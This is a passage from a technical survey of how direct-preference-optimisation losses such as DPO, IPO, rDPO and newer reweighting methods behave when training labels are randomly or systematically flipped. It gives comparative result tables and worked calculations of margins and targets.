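Several models won more often after training on worse labels. Random flips can't add information about what people prefer, so something else must have raised these win rates. It may have been chance, since the results are reported without margins of error. The flips may also have kept the policy closer to the reference policy. Chen, Malladi and colleagues found that a DPO model's win rate starts to fall once training moves it too far from the reference policy, so staying closer may have helped on this dataset.

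The results don't support a firm ranking of IPO and DPO, because the order depends on the evaluation. Without added flips, IPO was 3.6 points behind DPO in the main evaluation and 2.9 points ahead at a temperature of 0.7. On MT-bench, IPO did slightly better than DPO without added flips, but worse when 40 per cent of labels were flipped.

Flips can do more damage in other settings. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on UltraFeedback with SimPO, a loss that drops the reference policy and scores an answer by its average log-probability per token. On AlpacaEval 2, an automated benchmark, SimPO's length-adjusted win rate fell from 32.1 per cent without added flips to 25.1 per cent with 20 per cent of labels flipped. The unadjusted rate fell further, from 34.8 to 24.6 per cent. Three additional runs without flips averaged 31.4 per cent with a standard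 deviation of 1.4, so the drop is too large to attribute to the random seed.

Gao, Alon and Metzler's 2024 study of preference noise also concluded that alignment performance falls as the noise rate rises, according to *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*. But the size of the drop varies with the method and the evaluation. In Wu and colleagues' tests, flipping 40 per cent of labels lowered DPO's win rate by 5.4 points in one evaluation and not at all in the other, while flipping 20 per cent lowered SimPO's by 7 points.

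### A comparison from 2026

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* compares the loss functions using a larger model and a newer judge. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B for one pass on Reddit TL;DR and on Anthropic's dialogues, using LoRA, which updates a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. For each loss function, GPT-5.1 compared the model's answers to 800 test prompts with those of a DPO model trained at the same flip rate. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each loss function won and lost against DPO; the rest were ties. The percentages lost were calculated from the paper's combined score.

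| Loss | TL;DR, 20% flipped | TL;DR, 40% flipped | Dialogue, 20% flipped | Dialogue, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 14 won, 36 lost | 11 won, 26 lost | 19 won, 39 lost | 13 won, 22 lost |
| IPO | 10 won, 52 lost | 11 won, 24 lost | 18 won, 52 lost | 12 won, 23 lost |
| rDPO | 45 won, 13 lost | 52 won, 11 lost | 45 won, 19 lost | 41 won, 19 lost |

These results agree with the film-review test, in which rDPO beat DPO, while IPO and cDPO did worse than DPO. Among the losses that apply one rule to every pair, rDPO has the best record in these experiments, although IPO beat it on preference accuracy in Wu and colleagues' test with 30 per cent of labels flipped. The case for cDPO is the weakest, because it seldom beat DPO on any measure and its few leads in preference accuracy were 0.2 points or less.

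The comparisons described here don't include BCO or NCA, so they don't test the predictions derived earlier for those two losses. A flip test with several values of β could test them.

### Why IPO did not win

IPO's results were most likely weak because it trained with too large a β. Flipped labels affect IPO as a larger β would, so training at β = 0.1 with a flip rate of ε = 0.4 moves the policy only as far as training on clean labels at β = 0.5. To offset the flips, a developer would have to lower β to 0.02.

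There is no sign that the early experiments did this. Wu and colleagues used 0.1 for every loss. Chowdhury and colleagues list 0.1 for DPO and its variants, give no separate value for IPO, and don't report trying other values.

The split between IPO's accuracy and its win rate is consistent with this reading. Preference accuracy counts a small margin as much as a large one, so setting β too high does it little harm. The setting matters more for the win rate, where a judge reads the model's answers, because a policy that has barely moved writes much as it did before training.

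The 2026 comparison supports the same conclusion. On TL;DR, IPO's share of losses to DPO fell from 52 to 24 per cent as the flip rate rose from 20 to 40 per cent. It should have risen if IPO simply coped badly with wrong labels. Ties replaced most of those losses, growing from 39 to 64 per cent of the judge's verdicts. This would happen if both models stayed close to the reference policy at high flip rates, where flips most reduce the optimal margins of both loss functions.

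Lowering β might not fully offset the effect of flipped labels on IPO, because it also widens the spread of the targets around their average. At β = 0.02 and a flip rate of 40 per cent, the targets average 5, with a standard deviation of 24.5. Wu and colleagues tried lower values of β for DPO on film reviews with 40 per cent of labels flipped, and the model still did worse than one trained on clean labels. This is only indirect evidence, because DPO responds to flips differently from IPO. A fair test would tune β separately for each loss at each flip rate.

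The case for rDPO has the same gap. Part of its advantage over DPO may come from allowing larger margins, which DPO with a smaller β would also allow. These experiments don't separate that effect from the benefit of correcting for flipped labels.

### Too little training to test memorisation

The strongest theoretical argument for IPO is that when a model sees a mislabeled pair repeatedly, DPO can keep increasing the margin on the wrong label, while IPO stops at a finite target. These experiments hardly test that difference.

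The film-review test ran for 1,000 steps of 16 pairs each, or 1.6 passes through its 10,000 pairs. If the training program went through the whole dataset before repeating anything, no pair appeared twice in the first 625 steps, so DPO's drop to 0.72 at step 400 can't come from going over the same wrong labels again. An unstable run is a likelier cause, since the learning rate of 0.001 was 2,000 times the rate that Wu and colleagues used, though for a different model and dataset. Wu and colleagues' experiments and the 2026 comparison both used only one pass.

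Short training also protects rDPO, whose loss has no minimum on a pair labelled once. rDPO scored 0.99, so the missing minimum did no visible harm over 1.6 passes on a task with one simple rule to learn. The result could differ after ten passes over varied dialogue, where IPO's finite target would also have the best chance of helping.

### Random flips and real errors

Random flips are equally likely on easy and close pairs, whereas real labelling errors are more common on close ones. The film-review test makes this mismatch worse because Chowdhury and colleagues removed the closest pairs before adding noise. Many of their flips therefore contradict an obvious difference between a positive review and a negative one.

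Flipping labels at random could bias the results in either direction. Marking a terrible answer as better than an excellent one teaches the model something worse than swapping two similar answers does, so random flips may exaggerate the damage from each error. But obvious errors are also easier to offset or detect, because many other pairs contradict them. A method that handles them well may be worse at detecting real errors.

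Swapping labels doesn't reproduce ambiguity either. Wu and colleagues tried to imitate ambiguity by masking or replacing tokens in Anthropic's dialogues. As the masked share rose from 5 to 15 per cent, preference accuracy fell from 58.8 to 54.4 per cent for DPO and from 59.2 to 56.1 per cent for Dr. DPO. Damaging the text makes it harder to judge, which is different from people disagreeing about two clear answers. When people disagree, the right margin may be close to zero, and a test that counts one answer as correct would penalise a model for learning that margin.

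Systematic errors can reverse the ranking of methods. When Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues with randomly flipped labels, Dr. DPO beat DPO at every flip rate they tried. Cho and colleagues used the same model and dataset but flipped labels according to the answers' lengths, so that the data wrongly favoured shorter answers. Dr. DPO then fell below DPO once the flip rate reached 20 per cent. A plausible explanation is that a model can learn a consistent bias as easily as a real preference. A method that favours labels matching the model's current predictions would then give the biased labels more weight and the correct ones less.

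## Losses that reweight, relabel or set aside individual pairs

cDPO and rDPO apply one flip rate to every pair, so they can't treat a wrong label differently from a right one. Another family of methods tries to, using the policy's own fit as evidence. If training on many similar pairs has left one pair with a strongly negative margin, so that its implicit reward is higher for the rejected answer, the label on that pair is more likely than most to be wrong. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which networks learn general patterns first and fit individual noisy labels later. During that early period, disagreement between the policy and a label carries some information about the label.

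### Giving suspect pairs less weight

Dr. DPO, from Wu, Xie and colleagues, changes how training averages the losses in a batch. If ℓ is the DPO loss on a pair,

Dr. DPO loss = −β′ log[average of exp(−ℓ/β′)],

where β′ is a separate constant from β. A very large β′ gives the ordinary average. At β′ = 1, exp(−ℓ) is simply σ(βh), and each pair's DPO gradient gains a factor proportional to σ(βh). Take two pairs with margins of 20 and −20 at β = 0.1. DPO's gradient weights are 0.12 and 0.88, so the contradicted label pulls seven times as hard. Dr. DPO's extra factors are in the ratio 0.88 to 0.12, which makes the two pulls equal. At a margin of −50 the pull has almost vanished.

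*ROPO* goes further and drops pairs. It alternates between training with a noise-tolerant loss and recalculating which pairs to keep. Luo and colleagues describe the second step as learning a weight for each pair while the total weight stays fixed. If no weight can exceed 1, the total loss is lowest when ROPO keeps the pairs with the lowest losses and discards the rest. Discarding a mislabelled pair removes the harm, but also the information it would carry if reversed. In tests by Cho, Ahn and Yun, who developed the rival method PLC-DPO, ROPO's results varied widely. It won 59.6 per cent of comparisons with DPO after training on UltraFeedback without added flips. Over all 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, it averaged 46.7 per cent, and its worst result was 12.7 per cent.

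GAPO, from Cho, Kim and Kim, looks at how fragile a pair's margin is instead of how large it is. It uses SimPO's per-token margin. For each batch, it finds the small change in the model's parameters that lowers the average margin fastest, and measures every pair's margin again after that change. The drop in a pair's margin is its anchor gap, Γ. The pair's gradient weight is then

β σ(γ − βΓ),

where γ is a constant, so fragile pairs count for less. The weight doesn't depend on the margin itself, which means that the push on a pair need not fade as its margin grows.

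With 20 per cent of labels flipped at random, flipped pairs had a 16.9 per cent smaller weight than clean ones by the end of the first epoch. Only 30.1 per cent of the pairs in the lowest-weighted fifth had flipped labels, and Cho, Kim and Kim warn against using the weight to classify labels as noise. On AlpacaEval 2, Mistral-7B-Instruct trained on these data reached a length-adjusted win rate of 27.8 per cent with GAPO, 27.4 with Dr. DPO and 25.1 with SimPO. GAPO's lead over Dr. DPO is smaller than the variation between its own training seeds in runs without flips, and its extra calculation roughly doubles the time per step.

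*CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines two controls. The first, which starts after 30 per cent of training, mixes some of the reversed label's loss into the pairs where that loss is lower than the given label's. The difference between the two losses is −βh, so this step selects pairs by how negative their margins are. A cap keeps the average share of reversed loss in a batch at or below 0.3. The second control pulls losses above the batch's 70th percentile part of the way back to that level. The table shows results for Pythia-2.8B, trained on about 27,000 safety comparisons with random label flips. A classifier, MD-Judge, identified unsafe answers.

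| Loss | Win rate, no flips | Win rate, 30% flipped | Unsafe answers, no flips | Unsafe answers, 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2% | 41.8% | 57% | 69% |
| IPO | 45.3% | 42.2% | 62% | 69% |
| cDPO | 45.3% | 42.7% | 60% | 71% |
| rDPO | 46.5% | 43.0% | 58% | 66% |
| Dr. DPO | 57.4% | 52.9% | 17% | 32% |
| CompassDPO | 59.9% | 55.1% | 13% | 22% |

CompassDPO leads at both flip rates, but it already had most of that lead before any labels were flipped. Its win rate then fell by 4.8 points, twice as much as DPO's. These figures therefore reflect how well each loss trains a safe model on this dataset more than how well it withstands flips. A model that refused every request would also have a low unsafe share, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't specifically target needless refusals. When they tested the controls separately, limiting the largest losses helped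 more than mixing in reversed labels.

### Estimating the chance that a label is right

Weights can also come from an explicit model of how labels go wrong. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adapts a technique used since 1979 to judge unreliable annotators. It gives each annotator a reliability η, the probability that their label matches the true preference. Neither η nor the correctness of any label is known, so *RE-PO* estimates the two in alternation, using expectation-maximisation (EM).

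The worked pair has a margin of h = 5 at β = 0.1, so the policy predicts the recorded preference with probability p = σ(0.5) = 0.62. Suppose the flip rate is 0.2, which makes η = 0.8. The expectation step applies Bayes' rule to find the posterior probability w that the label is right:

w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)] = 0.498 / (0.498 + 0.076) = 0.87.

The maximisation step trains on the DPO loss with weight 0.87 for the recorded label and 0.13 for the reversed label, which has the form of cDPO with a flip rate of 0.13 on this pair. The step also resets each annotator's η to the average w of that person's labels. In practice, Cao and colleagues update both after every batch.

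The resulting push on the margin is w − p, compared with 1 − p under DPO. The table gives the same calculation for other margins.

| Margin h | Predicted preference p | Posterior w | RE-PO push | DPO push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| −5 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| −20 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.88 |
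| −50 | 0.007 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.99 |

When an annotator is right more than half the time (η > 1/2), RE-PO weakens the influence of suspect labels but doesn't reverse them. In that case w is larger than p, so the push still favours the recorded label, even at h = −20, where that label is probably wrong. The loss for the reversed label has the larger weight there, but its gradient is small because the policy already fits that label. Cao and colleagues write that a low w reverses the update, towards the true preference, but this doesn't follow from their formulas when η exceeds one half. The push equals that of the exact-likelihood loss described earlier, with η learned instead of assumed.

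Like that loss, RE-PO has no target margin for a pair labelled once. If the maximisation step ran to its optimum, the worked pair's margin would rise from 5 to 18.9. The next expectation step would raise w to 0.96, which moves the optimum to 32.7, and each further round would add another 13.9. Only training on other pairs, which updates the same network, can limit the margin.

The same procedure can wrap other losses. RE-PO sets p to the sigmoid of the reversed label's loss minus the recorded label's loss. For DPO this gives σ(βh) again. For IPO, with t = 1/(2β), the difference is

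(h + t)² − (h − t)² = 4th = 2h/β,

so p = σ(2h/β). Wrapping therefore removes the square and its finite target, and leaves DPO's logistic loss with 2/β in place of β. At β = 0.1 that is a factor of 20, and the push on a trusted label is nearly gone by h = 0.2, far short of IPO's target of 5. Cao and colleagues say that the new objective can differ from the original for losses of this kind. If the wrapped version beats IPO, the change of loss could explain the gain as well as the reliability estimates.

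*RE-PO* (ICLR 2026) reports that adding its method to existing losses raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rates of Mistral and Llama 3 models by up to 7.0 points. Cho, Ahn and Yun found no improvement over DPO in their 57 comparisons, where RE-PO won 49.2 per cent of the time on average.

Estimating one reliability per annotator doesn't help when an annotator errs mainly on certain kinds of pair. FA-DPO, from Xu and colleagues, instead uses a separate flip rate for each pair in the exact-likelihood loss. It estimates that rate with a logistic regression on the features described earlier, such as the answers' lengths, and alternates between training the regression and training the policy. If the estimated flip rate exceeds one half, the update does reverse direction.

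To test FA-DPO, Xu and colleagues built a second regression on the same family of features and flipped the label of every pair whose predicted flip probability was above 0.8. They adjusted the regression so that this rule flipped the required share of labels. The table shows results for Pythia-1B with 40 per cent of labels flipped. DeepSeek-V3 judged the trained model's answers against those of the model before preference training.

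| Loss | UltraFeedback accuracy | UltraFeedback win rate | HH Golden accuracy | HH Golden win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.87% | 64.35% | 58.63% | 26.85% |
| cDPO | 53.93% | 67.05% | 60.87% | 49.05% |
| rDPO | 47.67% | 57.80% | 56.80% | 54.10% |
| ROPO | 54.07% | 67.25% | 62.00% | 49.20% |
| FA-DPO | 70.77% | 69.80% | 98.83% | 78.60% |

Flipping labels hardly reduced FA-DPO's accuracy on HH Golden, a dataset with obvious differences between chosen and rejected answers. Without flips, its accuracy was 99.61 per cent. This is close to a best case, though, because the features almost determined which labels flipped, and FA-DPO used the right features to model the flips. Xu and colleagues made the task harder by giving it only the length features, but length alone predicted the simulated flips well. On UltraFeedback, FA-DPO's lead in win rate was under three points.

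FA-DPO's features include the average length of the two answers and the absolute difference in length, which don't change if the answers swap places. The regression can therefore represent annotators who make more mistakes on long answers, but not annotators who favour the longer answer in a pair.

### Reversing labels and recognising ties

RW-DPO, which Luo and colleagues published in October 2026, replaces 1 − ε in the exact-likelihood loss with a separate reliability w for each pair. If these weights were unconstrained, the model could fit any label by adjusting w, so RW-DPO adds a penalty on −log w. The penalty is zero at w = 1 and rises as w falls, but eventually levels off. Because it stays finite, a strong enough contradiction can push w all the way to 0. A pair with w = 0 trains as if its label were reversed, and one with w = ½ has no effect.

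The algorithm starts with an ordinary DPO run. It then divides each pair's margin βh by a robust estimate of the margins' standard deviation across the dataset, because margins grow during training and a fixed threshold would flag more and more pairs. Pairs whose standardised margin is above −c keep a weight of 1, and the rest get a lower weight from a closed formula. The algorithm then runs DPO with these weights and repeats the cycle.

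In the language-model test, c was 0.85. With the published settings, a pair two standard deviations on the wrong side gets a weight of 0.66 in the first pass. The weight settles at about 0.54 or above, however strongly the policy contradicts the label. RW-DPO can reverse labels, but in this test it only reduced their weight.

PLC-DPO sorts pairs into three states: clean, flipped or tied. Cho, Ahn and Yun subtract a running average from each pair's βh and divide by a running standard deviation to get z. The three states then have scores of

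- z/τ₁ plus a constant for clean,
- −z/τ₁ plus a constant for flipped,
- −|z|/τ₂ plus a constant for tied,

where τ₁ and τ₂ control how sharply the scores respond to z. A softmax turns the scores into weights, which mix three losses: DPO on the recorded label, DPO on the reversed label, and log(1 + e^|βh|), which is lowest at h = 0. Training begins as plain DPO, and the correction later enters most strongly on pairs where one state clearly dominates.

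Subtracting the average can make a pair count as evidence of a flip even when the policy agrees with its label. For example, if βh averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a pair at 0.25 has z = −0.5. This may be why PLC-DPO overestimates noise. In a test on Qwen2.5-7B, the flipped state's weight was 0.265 with 5 per cent of labels flipped and 0.470 with 30 per cent flipped.

Luo and colleagues compared the two methods using the PLC-DPO team's own code and recipe. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs for two epochs, with three random seeds. Each figure is the average win rate against DPO trained on unflipped labels, as judged by a reward model.

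| Loss | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | not included | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | not included | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

RW-DPO and PLC-DPO both held their win rates as the noise grew, while rDPO did not, even though it was given the true flip rate. This is the strongest evidence so far that treating pairs differently can beat a global correction under random flips. Why the two methods work is less clear. RW-DPO flagged only about 30 per cent of the flipped labels, along with 11 to 13 per cent of the clean ones, and at most half of its flags were right. PLC-DPO applied its correction to flipped pairs no more often than chance. Some of the benefit must therefore come from something other than finding wrong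 labels, which would also explain why both methods beat DPO when no flips were added.

Cho, Ahn and Yun report a more favourable result for how well PLC-DPO picks out flipped pairs. In their test with 20 per cent corruption, the flipped state's weight was higher for a flipped pair than for an unflipped one about 73 per cent of the time. Differences in the model or in how they corrupted the labels might explain the gap. They also found that removing the reversed loss lowered PLC-DPO's average win rate on four benchmarks from 59.0 to 51.6 per cent, while removing the tied state lowered it to 57.6.

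The tied state did help when ties were common. With 30 per cent of the training pairs exactly tied, PLC-DPO won 68.5 per cent of comparisons against DPO trained on the same data, and RE-PO won 51.6 per cent. The signal was much weaker for human disagreement. On MultiPref, the tied state's average weight was 0.081 for pairs with unanimous annotators, 0.090 for divided pairs and 0.100 for pairs that most annotators called a tie.

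If annotators could record ties, there is no need to guess which pairs are tied. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the Bradley-Terry model with older statistical models that give ties their own probability. In one of these, by Rao and Kupper, the first answer is preferred with probability σ(βh − α), the second with probability σ(−βh − α), and a tie has the remaining probability. With α = 1 and h = 0, a tie has a probability of 46 per cent. A recorded tie then pulls the margin towards zero, so DPO's lack of a target is no longer a problem for that pair. These models can't help when the annotation interface forced annotators to choose.

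### Why some flips cannot be found

The earlier limit on detecting flips, proved by Luo and colleagues, applies to every method that uses one label per pair. If 95 per cent of people agreed on each of the 19,852 pairs in their experiment, and flipped and intact labels were equally likely, the best test would still misjudge about 1,000 labels. To reduce the expected number of mistakes to one, the log-odds βh would have to be about 9.9, the natural logarithm of 19,852, which is why the theorem contains log n.

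According to the theorem, if every pair's log-odds exceed log n by a fixed proportion, the best tests recover every flip with probability approaching 1 as the dataset grows. But if a constant share of pairs has log-odds below some fixed limit, the probability of recovering every flip approaches 0 for any method. Preference datasets surely fall into the second case, since many of their pairs are close.

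A policy can improve even if many wrong labels stay hidden, so a developer does not need to find every flip. Luo and colleagues also prove that RW-DPO finds the clearer flips and learns the right direction of preference, even when a fixed share of labels is wrong. The proof assumes that a pair's log-odds are a weighted sum of fixed features, that preferences become more lopsided as the dataset grows, and that the initial DPO run has already learned almost the right direction. The theorem does not cover the settings used in their language-model runs.

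### When the model is wrong and the label is right

With all these methods, as with redescending losses, correct labels look like errors when they contradict a model's confident mistake. Suppose the shorter answer is better in 1,000 similar pairs, but annotators choose the longer one in 600 of them. DPO would learn a mild preference for longer answers, with log-odds of 0.41. The 400 correct labels would then have negative margins. Giving them less weight would strengthen the mistake, and reversing them would make all 1,000 labels wrong.

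The likelihood in RW-DPO can't rule out a policy that has every preference backwards. If we reverse the sign of every margin and replace every w with 1 − w, each recorded label keeps the same probability, so the backwards policy fits equally well. The penalty breaks the tie by favouring weights of 1, and the initial DPO run means that training starts from a policy fitted to the labels as recorded. Both safeguards assume that most labels are right.

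The usual first defence is a warm-up, which protects against acting on an untrained policy. Xu and colleagues flipped 20 per cent of labels on HH Golden and trained FA-DPO with three schedules. Accuracy was between 77 and 85 per cent without a period of training the flip model first, and between 97 and 99 per cent with one. When Cho, Ahn and Yun removed both the warm-up and the rule that holds back uncertain corrections, PLC-DPO's average win rate fell from 59.0 to 48.9 per cent. A warm-up wouldn't help with the 1,000 pairs above, because further DPO training on them strengthens the preference for the longer answer.

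A developer could address the objection more directly with trusted data, by asking experts to check a random sample of the pairs that a method flags. If fewer than half of the flagged labels are wrong, reversing them all would add more errors than it removes. By that standard, Luo and colleagues were right not to reverse labels in their language-model test. They tuned every method in their simulations on clean validation data, so those results assume that a developer has such data. Cho, Ahn and Yun checked PLC-DPO against an independent reward model and found that its rankings tended to contradict the labels that PLC-DPO flagged. This check is useful, but a reward model can share the policy's bias toward longer answers.

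Keeping suspect pairs in training also limits the damage. GAPO never reduces a weight to zero, CompassDPO limits how much reversed loss it uses in a batch, and RW-DPO's settings kept every weight above one half. With such limits, correct labels that contradict the policy can still accumulate and change it, but real errors also keep some influence.

### Random flips and structured flips

A method's performance under random flips doesn't reliably predict its performance under structured ones, as Cho, Kim and Kim showed for Dr. DPO using length-based flips. The table also includes GAPO and gives preference accuracy under both kinds of flip.

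| Loss | No flips | Random, 20% | Random, 40% | By length, 20% | By length, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 62.9% | 57.0% | 54.3% | 52.0% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2% | 64.2% | 58.8% | 49.2% | 44.9% |
| GAPO | 66.8% | 64.9% | 59.8% | 58.3% | 52.0% |

When labels are flipped at random, GAPO and Dr. DPO score within a point of each other. Dr. DPO's figures exactly match those of Wu and colleagues, so Cho, Kim and Kim may have reused them. When flips depend on length, Dr. DPO scores below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. GAPO does better with 20 per cent of labels flipped, but has no advantage over DPO with 40 per cent flipped.

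The simulations by Luo and colleagues measure the direction of the learned preferences separately from their overall error, which also includes their strength. Random flips left DPO with an angle of 0.383 radians between the learned and true directions, against 0.150 with correct labels, and RW-DPO reduced it only to 0.378. RW-DPO cut overall error much more, from 0.632 to 0.381, so under random flips it mostly restored the strength of the preferences. When flips depended on an irrelevant feature, the angle fell from 0.591 to 0.566, still far from the 0.153 that correct labels gave. RW-DPO removed most of the damage to direction only when every flip was on a clear-cut pair. In that case it caught 95 per cent of the flips, 91 per cent of the pairs it flagged were indeed flipped, and the angle fell from 0.150 to 0.092. Real errors, however, cluster on close pairs.

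Nearly all of these results come from teams testing their own methods, often with noise that suits the method, and their rankings conflict. Liu and colleagues found Dr. DPO far ahead of DPO in safety experiments, but Cho, Ahn and Yun found the two about level, with Dr. DPO winning 50.3 per cent of comparisons on average. Some tests are also too small to resolve the differences they report. One of PLC-DPO's noise comparisons used 80 prompts, which gives a standard error of over five percentage points, and its win rate rose from 65.6 to 71.3 per cent when the flip rate doubled from 10 to 20 per cent. Luo and colleagues, a rival team, came closest to replicating PLC-DPO. They reproduced its advantage over DPO, but used the original code, training data and judge. Other teams have yet to replicate most of the methods that appeared as preprints in 2026, including RW-DPO and CompassDPO.

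## Training on preference data as collected

Developers normally train on preference labels as collected, with an unknown number of errors. Comparing losses on such data is closer to real use than a flip test, but a loss may win for reasons other than its tolerance of wrong labels. Most direct comparisons of DPO, IPO, BCO and NCA date from 2024 and used models far weaker than today's, so their absolute scores are out of date. Later papers mostly include the older losses as baselines. In Liu and colleagues' 2026 safety experiments, for example, the win rates of DPO, IPO, cDPO and rDPO were within about two points of each other when no labels were flipped.

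### IPO, DPO and NCA on UltraFeedback

Chen and colleagues compared the losses on Mistral-7B using UltraFeedback, for which GPT-4 scored four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts. DPO, IPO and KTO used preference labels, while NCA and InfoNCA used the scores of all four answers. GPT-4 then graded the trained models out of 10 on MT-bench and judged the AlpacaEval comparisons that determined their win rates.

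| Loss | Training signal | MT-bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | none | 6.45 | 85.20% |
| KTO | preferences | 7.12 | 91.93% |
| DPO | preferences | 7.34 | 90.60% |
| IPO | preferences | 7.45 | 90.62% |
| NCA | scores | 7.52 | 90.31% |
| InfoNCA | scores | 7.63 | 92.35% |

IPO scores 0.11 points higher than DPO on MT-bench, a gap that one extra point on 18 of the benchmark's 160 answers would produce. The two losses are level on AlpacaEval. The training recipes may also differ. Chen and colleagues label the DPO model Zephyr-β, the name of a public model, but they trained the IPO and KTO models in their own pipeline and picked the best of five values of β for each.

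NCA's lead over DPO seems to come from the extra answers. With only two answers per prompt, NCA scored 7.32 on MT-bench, and InfoNCA, whose loss is then nearly the same as DPO's, scored 7.38. Human raters comparing answers to MT-bench prompts preferred NCA to DPO 59.4 per cent of the time. But they also preferred a version of DPO that pairs the best answer with each of the other three, choosing it over ordinary DPO 58.1 per cent of the time, though it scored only 7.22 on MT-bench.

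GPT-4 both labelled the training data and graded the results. If it systematically favours a certain style, the labels contain that bias, and a model that learns it scores higher on the benchmark. This experiment therefore can't detect harm from errors that GPT-4 makes consistently.

The choice of loss mattered much less than the presence of a reference policy. When Chen and colleagues removed the reference policy from the implicit reward, InfoNCA's MT-bench score fell from 7.63 to 4.65 and NCA's from 7.52 to 5.82. The KL divergence rose roughly ninefold for both losses.

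### Summing or averaging over tokens

IPO's best β in that comparison was 0.5, which gives a target margin of 1. How far that lets the model move depends on the implementation. The formula of Azar and colleagues sums the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, while some implementations divide that sum by the number of tokens before computing the loss.

The table shows the effect of this when both answers have 300 tokens. The last column converts the averaged target back into a margin for the whole answer.

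| β | Target with sums | Whole-answer target with averages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 1,500 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 300 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 150 |
| 30 | 0.017 | 5 |

Averaging can therefore disable the protection that IPO's finite target is supposed to give. Suppose a wrong label has already moved the whole-answer margin to 5 at β = 0.1. IPO with sums has reached its target and stops, but with averages the margin is 5/300 = 0.017 and the push is still 99.7 per cent of its starting strength. DPO's push at the same point has fallen to 76 per cent. To make the averaged loss stop at a whole-answer margin of 5, a developer has to set β to 30.

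The two versions also treat length differently. Suppose the chosen answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one 150, and training lowers the log-probability of each answer by 30. The whole-answer margin stays at zero, but the per-token averages fall by 0.1 and 0.2, so the averaged margin rises to +0.1 and the loss computed from it falls. If training instead lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.1, the averaged margin stays at zero and the whole-answer margin drops to −15.

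Averaging amounts to applying IPO to a policy rescaled by raising each answer's probability to the power 1/length and then normalising. But the deployed model generates text from the original policy, so the guarantee that IPO finds the best policy for its objective no longer applies to that model.

Hugging Face's TRL library originally summed the log-probabilities for IPO. In January 2024, after consulting the researchers who proposed IPO, TRL's developers changed the code to use averages and repeated their comparison of 7B models on MT-bench. After the correction, IPO performed about as well as DPO and better than KTO on paired data. Averaging improved IPO's results at the values of β they tried, but this doesn't support the claim that a tight target helps, because the target is so far away when the log-probabilities are averaged.

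Clay-Atlas' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* (2024) reproduces TRL's code from 2 January 2024, when TRL had four losses: DPO's logistic loss, the hinge loss of SLiC, IPO and a paired form of KTO. TRL has since added others, including NCA, rDPO and a paired form of BCO. DPO remains the default, with β = 0.1. All these losses use the same β setting, so a developer who switches from DPO to IPO without changing it gets a target of 5 per token.

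The earlier explanation for IPO's low win rates in the flip experiments, that β was too large, assumes that log-probabilities were summed over tokens. If an experiment averaged them instead, the model probably could not reach the target, and the results need a different explanation.

### Online IPO on summaries

The strongest result for IPO on unaltered data comes from Calandriello and colleagues, who trained a 770-million-parameter model to summarise news articles. During training, the model wrote two new summaries of each article. A separate 3-billion-parameter model, trained on 92,820 human comparisons of Reddit summaries, estimated the probability p that people would prefer one to the other. PaLM 2, an older Google model, judged the results on 2,000 prompts per comparison.

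Online IPO beat online DPO in 60.8 per cent of comparisons, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points across pairs of training runs. It also beat SLiC in 60.8 per cent and a reinforcement-learning baseline in 79.1 per cent, while DPO beat the same baseline in 72.7 per cent. The study was more careful than most. Calandriello and colleagues tried five values of β from 0.1 to 10 for each loss, chose the best checkpoint, retrained with three random seeds, and evaluated the new runs on prompts they hadn't used to choose the settings.

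However, it doesn't test the problem that motivated IPO. The training loss counts each summary as the winner in proportion to p, instead of picking one winner, so even DPO has a finite target whenever p is below 1. The best β was 1 for IPO and 5 for DPO. The table gives the target margins at those settings, treating each pair separately and assuming the code sums for both losses or averages for both.

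| Estimated preference p | DPO target, β = 5 | IPO target, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.49 |

After tuning, DPO and IPO have almost the same targets for moderate preferences and differ mainly where the preference model is very confident. IPO's advantage could come from discounting that confidence, as its theory would predict, or from the coarse grid of β values, which had nothing between 1 and 5 for DPO.

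These targets also look too small to be whole-answer margins. If log-probabilities are summed over tokens and β = 1, IPO's ideal policy can change the ratio of two summaries' probabilities by at most a factor of e ≈ 2.7 from the starting model. Such a policy would win at most about 62 per cent of comparisons with the starting model. Yet the trained model beat the reinforcement-learning baseline, presumably a stronger opponent, 79 per cent of the time. The code may have averaged over tokens, although the printed formulas don't. Alternatively, the evaluation may have sampled at a low temperature, or the trained policy may have been far from the ideal one.

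The offline versions, which learn from a fixed dataset as in the rest of these comparisons, did much worse. Calandriello and colleagues note that their setup favours online training because the starting model could already write good summaries. When they varied β, online IPO and DPO behaved similarly at small values, but IPO's win rate fell faster at large ones. That fits the earlier calculation that IPO allows smaller margins than DPO at the same β.

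The judge, PaLM 2, was told only to pick the better summary. In the original DPO experiments, GPT-4 was biased towards longer summaries when given a similar instruction. PaLM 2 could have the same bias, so longer summaries might explain part of IPO's lead.

### IPO can decline with further training too

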